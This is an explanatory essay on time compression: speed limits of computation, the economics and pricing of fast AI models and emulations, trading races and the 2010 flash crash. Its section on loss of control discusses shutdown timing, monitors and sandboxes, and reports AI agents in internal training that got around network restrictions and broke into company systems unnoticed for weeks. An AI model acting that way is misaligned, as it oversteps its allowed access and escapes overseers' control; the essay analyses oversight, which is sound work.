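# Anders Sandberg on Time Compression and the Economics of Very Fast Minds

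## What time compression is and how far it could go

Time compression occurs when a computation or other automated process becomes faster relative to the processes around it. For example, the computer's part of a job might drop from an hour to a second while the people who use the result work at the same pace. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the subject in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), published in the journal Foresight. He gives reasons to expect computation to keep getting faster, then considers how that would affect the economy, risk, ethics and governance. The title plays on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture about building very small things.

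Sandberg had discussed the same ideas a little over two years earlier on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions. The show notes for the episode, *Anders Sandberg on the Ethics of Time Compression in Computing* (2016), cover topics including Moore's law, quantum limits, productivity, high-frequency trading, flash crashes and loss of control. The last topic is whether we can speed up humans too.

In the paper's abstract, Sandberg says that computation today is far from the physical limits on processing speed. Better algorithms may matter as much as better hardware, though they are hard to predict or bound. Communication and sensing already run at the physical speed limits, so the remaining gains are mostly in bandwidth, which delivers more data per second but no sooner. He says speed is valuable for productivity, timeliness, early results and changes to feedback loops. The dangers he lists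 include loss of control when people cannot track fast change, systemic risk, asynchrony (parts of a system falling out of step), wider inequality, competition that erodes safety, and fast decisions based on very little data. The abstract discusses only computing and automated processes, and the arguments about very fast minds below come from other authors.

### Fast compared with what

If every process in the world, including clocks and brains, doubled its speed overnight, nobody would notice. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a less extreme case, in which a society of software minds lives inside a computer while biological people watch from outside. If extra computing power speeds up the simulated people and their surroundings by the same factor, they notice no change inside the simulation. If they can see the real world, it appears to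 slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent.

Outsiders can at first record what goes on inside and replay it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment is too slow, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter adds an argument from information theory. An efficient society compresses its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, so outsiders might eventually mistake the society for a curious physical phenomenon. This argument is weaker than the one about lag, because it assumes that the insiders compress everything, and Hutter allows that they might choose to talk to outsiders in slow motion, at least for a while.

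Uneven speedups are closer to Sandberg's subject. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to reason about it. Hutter's fast agent is therefore more reflective but less informed, which fits Sandberg's warning about fast decisions made on little data.

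### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known picture of a fast mind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. He distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which is made of many smaller minds working together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

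Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces Bostrom's examples of an emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds, write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. The last figure is too high for a fall of one metre, which takes about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at this speed. At a million times human speed, the emulation could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours would become eight million hours, or about 913 years, so the claim is roughly right. It is conservative in one respect, because those hours include no sleep and amount to 4,000 human working years of 2,000 hours each.

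Serial speed is how fast one chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the last. Parallelism means doing many steps, or running many copies, at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with an internet search. One person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would, because they mostly repeat each other's work. Groups also have to spend time communicating, and they depend on the task being divisible. According to the guide, a group may benefit from its diversity of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

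Quality is harder to define. Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and it seems unlikely that a dog could learn algebra if its brain ran a thousand times faster. But the distinction between speed and quality is less clear in software. Many AI algorithms return better answers when given more computing, so a faster machine with the same deadline can make better decisions, provided that the algorithm uses the extra steps.

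### The physical ceiling

Of the limits in the podcast notes, the Margolus–Levitin limit bears most directly on speed. A computer works by passing from one physical state to another, and a step counts only if a measurement could tell the new state from the old with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system cannot reach an orthogonal state in less than

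t = h / 4E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Earlier bounds used the spread of the energy in place of the average. Since a system with a modest average can have an enormous spread, those bounds left room for arbitrarily fast change on a fixed energy budget, and the new result closed that loophole. A system that flips back and forth between two states can make 4E/h changes a second. A long run through different states, which is closer to real computing, can manage half that. One extra joule therefore buys at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. Physicists still treat the limit as fundamental, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the rather restricted set of systems that reach it exactly.

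Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass went into computing, E would be mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the machine could perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. (Lloyd uses the two-state rate, so the sustained figure is half as large.) But its memory would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, and just clearing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd's more conservative estimate, for ordinary matter with a bit stored on each atomic nucleus, is 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Each of those combines many elementary steps, but the gap is still enormous, so Sandberg's claim about headroom looks safe.

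The headroom is in total operations, though, and does not carry over directly to serial speed. Lloyd shows that his limit is the same however the designer divides the energy among logic gates, because using more gates makes each one proportionally slower. In the litre-sized laptop, each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, while light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine. Each bit could therefore flip billions of times before a signal from the first flip reached the far side, which makes the computer highly parallel. Lloyd has to compress it into a black hole to make it fully serial.

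The Bekenstein bound, also in the podcast notes, limits how much information fits in a region but does not directly limit how fast anything happens. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, gives it as S ≤ 2πER/ħc, where S is the entropy of a system with total energy E inside a sphere of radius R, ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. It applies to complete, isolated systems whose own gravity is weak. Bekenstein argues that several supposed counterexamples fail because they leave out part of the energy, such as that of the walls that hold the system together. For a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, the formula allows about 10⁴² bits, far above the 10³¹ or so that Lloyd estimates for his laptop, so the bound is not the limiting factor for that machine. It is also less firmly established as a general limit on information than popular accounts suggest.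 Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested it on a model channel between a stationary sender and an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits stayed within the bound, but a weaker quantum resource, the zero-bit, exceeded it unless restrictions on space and energy applied to the sender as well as the receiver.

### Light and algorithms

Signals cannot travel faster than light because, under special relativity, a signal that did could arrive before it was sent. If a signal covers a distance Δx in a time Δt, at a speed u greater than c, then for an observer moving in the same direction at speed v, the time between sending and arrival is proportional to Δt − vΔx/c². This is negative when v exceeds c²/u, which is less than c, so an observer could move that fast. For that observer, the signal arrives before it is sent. If a second such signal carried a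 reply back, the reply could arrive before the original message was sent.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which is about one clock cycle of a modern chip. Faster computing doesn't make signals travel faster, so as processing speeds up, the wait for each message lasts more computing steps, both inside a machine and between fast minds in different places.

Algorithms have no known comparable limit, because a proof would have to cover every possible method for a task, including those nobody has thought of yet. Sorting a list is an example. A naive method compares every item with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. A good method needs about 20 million, a gain of 25,000 times on the same hardware. Any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because n items have n! possible orders and each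 comparison has two outcomes. But this minimum doesn't apply to algorithms that sort numbers by looking at their digits instead.

Prediction is no easier, since a better algorithm is a new idea and there is no general recipe for finding one. No procedure can take any program and return the fastest equivalent, because it could be used to decide questions about program behaviour that Alan Turing's results show to be undecidable. Hutter gives the example of chess, where perfect play is defined exactly as a search of every line to the end of the game. That search would take an impractical amount of computation, and we can't tell from the definition how much less another method might need.

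### The dispute over clock speed

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch, argued in a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, against using clock rates to judge how much faster machines already are than brains. An AI chip ticks about a billion times a second and a neuron fires between 1 and 100 times, which suggests an advantage of ten million or more.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all those before it, so the time per token measures serial speed. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a clock tick lasts about a nanosecond, but reading from the nearest memory cache takes some 30 ticks, and a matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model might need 200 of these in sequence for each token, which would take 20 milliseconds. That is 50 tokens a second,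 which Erdil puts not far from human reading speed. It is also 20 million ticks per token, enough to cancel the whole supposed advantage. One commenter objected that the same adjustment should apply to brains, since a single neuron firing is no more a thought than a single tick is. Erdil agreed and took this as another reason to drop the comparison.

More chips help only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as the sum of two parts:

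time per token = 2 · L · r · t · (√N − 1) + M / (N · B)

N is the number of chips, L the number of layers in the model, r the number of times per layer that the chips must pool their results, and t the delay of one hop between chips. M is the size of the model in bytes and B the rate at which one chip reads its memory. Adding chips increases the first part, because more chips have to communicate, and shrinks the second, because each chip has less to read. Speed therefore peaks at some number of chips, and adding more slows every token down, regardless of budget. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, 80 layers and four poolings per layer, running on H100 chips with one-microsecond hops, is fastest at about 26 chips, where it produces about 240 tokens a second.

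Several commenters on the 2024 post thought that Erdil had conceded the main point. One wrote that fifty tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a developer types. Erdil put the gap at about 1.3 orders of magnitude, based on perhaps 20 words a second for the model and one for a quick typist. He contrasted this with multiplication, where computers beat people by ten or more orders of magnitude. His main answer was that a system built for one narrow task can run very fast, but serial speed tends to fall as systems become more general and take on harder work. He argued that anyone who ranks GPT-4 above humans on token rate should also rank a pocket calculator above GPT-4. Another commenter suggested comparing times on the harder tasks that both people and models can do, and put the models of the day one to two orders of magnitude ahead on that measure.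 This seems the fairest of these tests because it holds quality roughly fixed.

In 2026, ordinary service for large models is still close to Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second, but that figure is not a ceiling, because specialised hardware is much faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at about two and a half times that, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's largest model. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the chipmaker Cerebras runs the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median provider's speed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who puts GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark above 1,200.

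The most extreme case is a chip with a single model built into its circuits, described by Willison (2026) in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. That speed is nearly 7,000 words a second by Erdil's conversion, which is close to four orders of magnitude faster than a typist but more than three short of the seven orders that clock rates seemed to imply. The chip also shows the trade-off most clearly, because its model dates from 2024, has 8 billion parameters, and runs in heavily compressed form.

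## What speed is worth and what it costs

Of the four sources of value that Sandberg lists, productivity depends least on speed itself. A programmer who waits ten minutes for each answer gets more done if the wait falls to one minute. But a company that wants a million documents translated by next month can use a thousand slow machines as easily as a few fast ones, and will choose whichever is cheaper. The prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* reflect this. In November 2026, batch jobs on its newest models cost half the standard rate, and background requests cost 30% less than standard if the customer allows two hours, or 40% less for eight hours.

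Timeliness matters when a result is useful only before a certain moment. A forecaster can use a computer that predicts tomorrow's weather in an hour, but not one that takes 25 hours. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the example of engineers who use a fast model during a computer system outage to read logs and find the likely cause.

Getting a result sooner is useful even without a deadline, because its benefits start sooner and so does any work that depends on it. If a change saves a factory a million dollars a month, finding it a month earlier saves another million. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects the faster model to let them fit several rounds into a working day.

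For changes to feedback loops, Sandberg's abstract uses the phrase "cybernetic feedback shifts" without defining it. Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, so one reading is that a faster controller can change the kind of behaviour a system shows. A standard equation from control theory illustrates this:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the error the controller is meant to remove, k is how strongly it corrects, and τ is the age of the reading it acts on. If kτ is below about 0.37, the error dies away smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 the system overshoots and swings back, but the swings shrink. Above 1.57 the corrections make the swings grow. A controller that acts on readings one second old therefore has to correct gently. If the delay falls to a tenth of a second, it can correct ten times as hard and stay stable.

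The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that anyone managing a physical system that sways or vibrates needs a reaction time close to the system's shortest natural period. Human limb periods and reaction times are both a fraction of a second. Emulations, which Hanson calls ems, would want faster brains if they had smaller bodies, but reacting much faster than the body can move would rarely be worth the cost.

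### Races

When the whole reward goes to whoever is first, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. Sandberg discussed such winner-take-all markets in his 2016 podcast. High-frequency trading is the best-measured example.

Stock exchanges generally process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When the price of a share-index future moves in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly mispriced, and the first trader to reach it takes the profit. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied these opportunities in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Between 2005 and 2011, competition among traders cut the median duration of an opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on a typical one hardly changed.

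In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see the losers of races as well as the winners. They found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, though no single firm always won.

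They estimated that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. The figures leave out any benefits from the rest of high-frequency trading. Still, they show that speed can be worth a great deal to whoever has it and very little to anyone else. It is hard to see who gains when a share price is correct a few microseconds sooner, whereas ending an outage sooner helps everyone who uses the system.

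### The cost of a fast em

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, up to perhaps a million times human speed, because brains are highly parallel and their cells are slow, which leaves the hardware plenty of time to compute each signal. Beyond that range, each extra 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, and this premium would rise without limit as speed approached a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

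In *Scales*, a chapter of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest at which cost still rises nearly in proportion to speed. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres a second and along circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute in 10,000 switching cycles whether a neuron fires, the em would run a million times faster than a brain.

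The estimate depends heavily on those record-breaking circuits, and Hanson adds that energy and cooling costs could rule them out. On a chip with an ordinary one-nanosecond clock, 10,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, so the same program would run only about 2,000 times faster than a neuron. Even that assumes the chip never waits for memory or other chips.

Very slow ems have a cost problem too, because an em needs as much memory to store its mind at low speed as at high speed. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning, which amounts to a simple formula:

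cost per hour = m + c · s

where m is the cost of memory, s is the em's speed and c is the cost of computing per unit of speed. Halving the speed nearly halves the bill while computing dominates, but saves little once memory does. Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

Dividing the formula by s gives the cost of a fixed amount of thinking, m/s + c, which is nearly constant at ordinary speeds and above. In Hanson's linear range, an em that thinks a thousand times faster costs a thousand times more per hour but finishes a job in a thousandth of the time, so the job costs about the same.

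### The cost of a fast language model

Language models are very different. The delay while chips pool their results sets a maximum speed at any price. Without that delay, Erdil explains, a provider could keep buying speed. Spreading each matrix multiplication over eight times as many chips would make it four times faster at twice the cost per token. On H100 chips, each pooling takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data the chips exchange, and starting the next calculation takes about 4 more. The 80-layer model from the earlier example pools its results 320 times per token, so these fixed delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds. That would hold it below 290 tokens a second even if memory and arithmetic took no time.

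Speculative decoding loosens the limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that meet a statistical test. The test ensures that each possible output is as likely as it would be if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token.

He estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, can generate at most 215 tokens a second with speculative decoding, using 14 chips to serve a single request. The efficient speed is 116 tokens a second, with 54 chips serving 247 requests at once for $1.10 per million tokens. At the paper's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the maximum speed costs about $36 per million tokens, roughly 33 times as much for less than twice the speed.

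"Efficient" here depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumes that the value of a token is proportional to its speed raised to a power α, and he looks for the speed that gives the most value per dollar. He writes in the text that an α of about 3 fits market data from 2024, but the caption of his table of efficient DeepSeek figures gives 4. Doubling the speed makes a token 8 times as valuable if α is 3 and 16 times as valuable if α is 4.

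New chips have raised the maximum speed slowly. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's model gives 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of 45% over two generations. But this maximum applies to a particular hardware design. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which runs on Cerebras chips, launched in August 2026 at up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed.

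### The market price of speed

AI companies now sell the same model at different speeds, so customers can see what speed costs them. If price rises as speed to the power k, then

k = ln(price multiple) / ln(speed multiple)

In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times normal speed for six times the normal price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. This gives a k of about 2.0. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it cut the price of fast mode by two thirds, to twice the standard rate, which puts k at 0.76.

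The same multiple, twice the standard price, is now common for faster output. OpenAI's Fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and its fast mode costs $16 and $80. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra are identical at both speeds.

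Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the GPT-6.2 models it costs three times the standard rate through February 2027, and six times after that. OpenAI's price list doesn't include speeds, so the last two rows below assume the 14-fold speedup of the August preview.

| Service | Speed | Price per token | k | Price per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
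| Anthropic fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 2.0 | 15× |
| Anthropic and OpenAI fast modes, late 2026 | 2.5× | 2× | 0.76 | 5× |
| Ultrafast on GPT-6.2, to February 2027 | 14× | 3× | 0.42 | 42× |
| Ultrafast on GPT-6.2, from March 2027 | 14× | 6× | 0.68 | 84× |

In Hanson's linear range k would be zero, since a fixed amount of thinking would cost the same at any speed. All these services charge extra for speed, though a k below 1 means the price per token rises more slowly than the speed. These are list prices, not the providers' costs. Anthropic's price multiple fell from six to two in under four months while the speed multiple stayed the same, probably more because of competition and spare capacity than because of cheaper hardware.

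The prices also cast some doubt on Erdil's α. A customer with an α of 3 would value a token delivered 2.5 times as fast about 16 times as highly, and would have eagerly accepted Anthropic's original offer. The software developer Martin Alderson calls the prices of these fast modes "eye watering" and has met nobody who uses them for daily work. This is one developer's impression, but Anthropic also advises its customers to use standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

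### Bottlenecks

Alderson expects demand for speed to level off, because the model is only one part of a job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. However large s gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

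Alderson gives rough numbers for one turn of an AI agent that writes code. At 50 tokens a second, the turn takes 65 seconds: 40 for the model, 15 for the software tools it calls, and 10 for a person to review the result. A model five times faster would take 8 seconds, but the other 25 would not change, so the turn would take 33 seconds, about half as long as before. Even an infinitely fast model would leave a 25-second turn, a speedup of 2.6 times.

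The fixed part of the job can also shrink. If a second fast model did the reviewing, the minimum time would drop towards 15 seconds, and faster tools would lower it further. People can also use the extra speed to attempt larger jobs, in which the model does a larger share of the work. Amdahl's law describes the gain on a given job with a given division of labour, so it is less useful for predicting what happens once people reorganise the work.

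A fast model can also waste time. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. In one case, a coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed substantial changes made just before launch.

### Growth and the pace of research

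Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, applied the bottleneck argument to progress as a whole in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He argued that thinking alone does not cure diseases or discover new particles, because biologists have to wait for processes in cells and bodies that they cannot speed up, and physicists need to build colliders. Kelly accepted that AI would accelerate science, but expected the pace to depend largely on the physical world.

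By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes 80% of the time in a research project, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it in a fifth of the time. If thinking takes 20%, they would still need 80% of the time. Hanson likewise notes that factors other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project can be finished. Researchers who think better could still shorten the slow part by choosing more informative experiments or avoiding unnecessary ones, but they could not speed up a trial that has to follow its patients for five years.

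Mathematics has hardly any such waits, and Alderson names it as an area where more speed would still help. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A human-led project at Imperial College London, begun in 2024, had allowed five years just to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s.

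However, those 11 days do not show how fast any one agent worked. Even two dozen agents would have put in 264 agent-days, so much of the gain may have come from parallelism. The task suited parallel work well because mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and the team could divide up its steps. Searching for a new proof is harder to divide because nobody knows in advance which steps the proof will need.

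AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. Much of it is thinking and programming, but researchers also wait for training runs and compete for chips. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one leading lab. This was its main evidence for moving its forecast much earlier, to say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimate concerns the pace of a whole lab, which depends on the number and quality of its AI systems as well as their serial speed. It is therefore better evidence against Kelly's pessimism than for the value of fast minds in particular.

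In a small example of AI making AI more efficient, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to work on the software that runs the model, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a July 2026 post on its developer forum. The changes cut serving costs by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Five successive gains of 15% would double efficiency, but each would require savings not already found.

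## How speed gaps affect control, coordination and equality

The first danger on Sandberg's list is losing control of a process because it has sped up. Whether a controller is fast enough depends on the process it controls, so speeding up the process weakens control even if the controller hasn't changed. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute works well in a living room, which warms slowly, but it would be useless on a chemical reactor that can overheat in ten seconds.

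### Acting on old information

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety engineering to AI. In their model, an organisation and the AI system it runs form a control loop, in which people monitor the system and act on it through commands, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown. They list control procedures that are too slow as one kind of failure. If the AI acts faster than people can react, people have to rely on predictions, which may be poor for a complex system. If the AI is also working against them, the outcome depends partly on which side can observe, decide and act sooner. They classify ways of losing control but do not estimate how likely each one is.

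A shutdown works only if three delays fit into the time available:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(irreversible)

The right-hand side is the time until the system does something nobody can undo. The last delay on the left can be short. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In that time, one stream of text at 300 tokens a second produces about 10,500 tokens, or roughly a thousand lines of code at ten tokens a line. A thousand agents running in parallel would produce about a million lines.

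Noticing a problem takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and the same stream would produce 540,000 tokens in that time. Understanding the problem can take longer still. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A faster off switch would not have helped in those weeks, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

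*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts this incident and builds the time limit into its definition of control. Under that definition, identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. If a step is irreversible, they must be able to prevent it beforehand. The paper calls for AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. A company whose building time keeps falling while its checking time stays the same is losing control by this definition, even if every off switch works.

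The obvious remedy is to automate the fast part of the job, so that people write the rules at their own pace and machines apply them. OpenAI's monitors inspect model activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If Control Room itself fails, it stops model output. Containment also helps because it delays the irreversible step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (closed-off test environments) as the safeguard during research, though the agents in the 2026 incident were already supposed to be in closed environments. These measures deal with the speed gap fairly well, but they depend on someone having foreseen what the monitors should look for.

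### The flash crash

People can also lose control of a system when every part of it works as designed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 10% within 15 minutes and recovered most of the loss by three o'clock. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $40 to one cent. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent five months on the official report.

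The report traces the crash to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners. That was only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading, but the way the fund sold them mattered. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

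High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the futures fell about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets were buying futures and selling shares, which carried the fall into the stock market (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's timings). From 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders mostly passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the total volume, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

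This trading looked like a busy market, although few outside buyers were left. It also led the fund's program to sell more, because at a rate of 9%, an extra 27,000 contracts of volume calls for about 2,400 more sales over the next minute. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official lessons, including that high volume does not reliably show that a market has enough buyers and sellers, and that interactions between automated programs can quickly drive them away.

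At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. A person can hardly read a screen in five seconds, so the pause probably worked by interrupting the trading programs' reactions to each other and giving new buy orders time to arrive.

Almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London, with helping to cause it. He had pushed prices down by using a program to place about $200 million of sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation. Chesterman (2020) describes the case in *Move Fast and Break Things* and concludes that the crash can hardly be blamed on algorithms, since the software did what Sarao told it to do. That seems to understate the algorithms' role. Sarao's orders help to explain the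 selling pressure, but he did not tell other firms' programs to trade the same contracts among themselves, and nobody designed the feedback between their trading and the fund's selling.

### Circuit breakers and their limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 to interrupt human panic. Under the New York rules in force in 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow before 2:30 pm would have halted trading for half an hour, and a 20% fall after 2 pm would have closed the market. That year's flash crash began at 2:32 and stopped just short of 10%, so neither rule applied.

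Regulators then added a rule that would stop trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In 2011 they also tightened the rule for the whole market, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 would trigger a halt.

Chesterman argues that slowing decisions down will not solve every problem of speed. The first circuit breakers gave frightened people time to be rational, but trading programs do not panic. Circuit breakers also respond only to the symptom they measure. A rule triggered by falling share prices is not designed to catch one firm's mistaken orders, such as those a faulty program placed at the brokerage firm Knight Capital in 2012. Knight lost almost half a billion dollars, which effectively ended the company.

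Chesterman's best example comes from online shopping. If a seller's program matches every price cut at once, its rivals gain nothing by cutting prices, and their programs may all settle on higher ones without any agreement between the firms. Unlike a market crash, this gives regulators no sudden event to interrupt, and they may never detect the harm. One proposal would make sellers wait before changing a price, for 12 hours in some markets. This might restore the reward for cutting prices first, but it would also delay useful changes. Chesterman expects regulators to need new rules and institutions, as well as some AI systems of their own for investigation and enforcement.

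Some remedies reduce the value of speed without stopping the market. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who measured the trading races between Chicago and New York, propose that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that being a few microseconds ahead would rarely matter. Victor Galaz and Jon Pierre group responses to ultrafast markets into more transparency, slowing down and decoupling, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast*. Decoupling means weakening the links that let trouble spread, as the one between futures and shares did in 2010, but the same links normally keep prices consistent. Galaz and Pierre acknowledge that all three kinds of response are highly contentious.

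### How far apart fast minds can talk

Asynchrony comes partly from distance. If two minds run s times faster than a human and tolerate a delay of T in their own time between speaking and hearing the start of a reply, the greatest distance between them is

d = cT / 2s

where c is the speed of light. Suppose T is 0.1 seconds, a delay that people barely notice. At human speed, d is 15,000 kilometres, which is most of the way to the other side of the Earth. Minds a thousand times faster have to be within 15 kilometres of each other, and minds a million times faster within 15 metres. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which cuts the last two figures to 10 kilometres and 10 metres.

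Fast minds that are too far apart to hold a conversation can still exchange messages. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 37 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back. That delay would feel like 37 seconds to minds running a thousand times faster than humans, and like about ten hours to minds running a million times faster. Differences in speed cause delays even between minds in the same place. If a person pauses for one second, a listener running a thousand times faster waits almost 17 minutes.

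Financial markets already show a mild form of this. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the futures exchange in Chicago and the share exchanges near New York. Hundreds of trading races as short as those in London could finish back to back in one city before news of the first race reached the other city. Traders in the two places therefore cannot share a single current view of the market.

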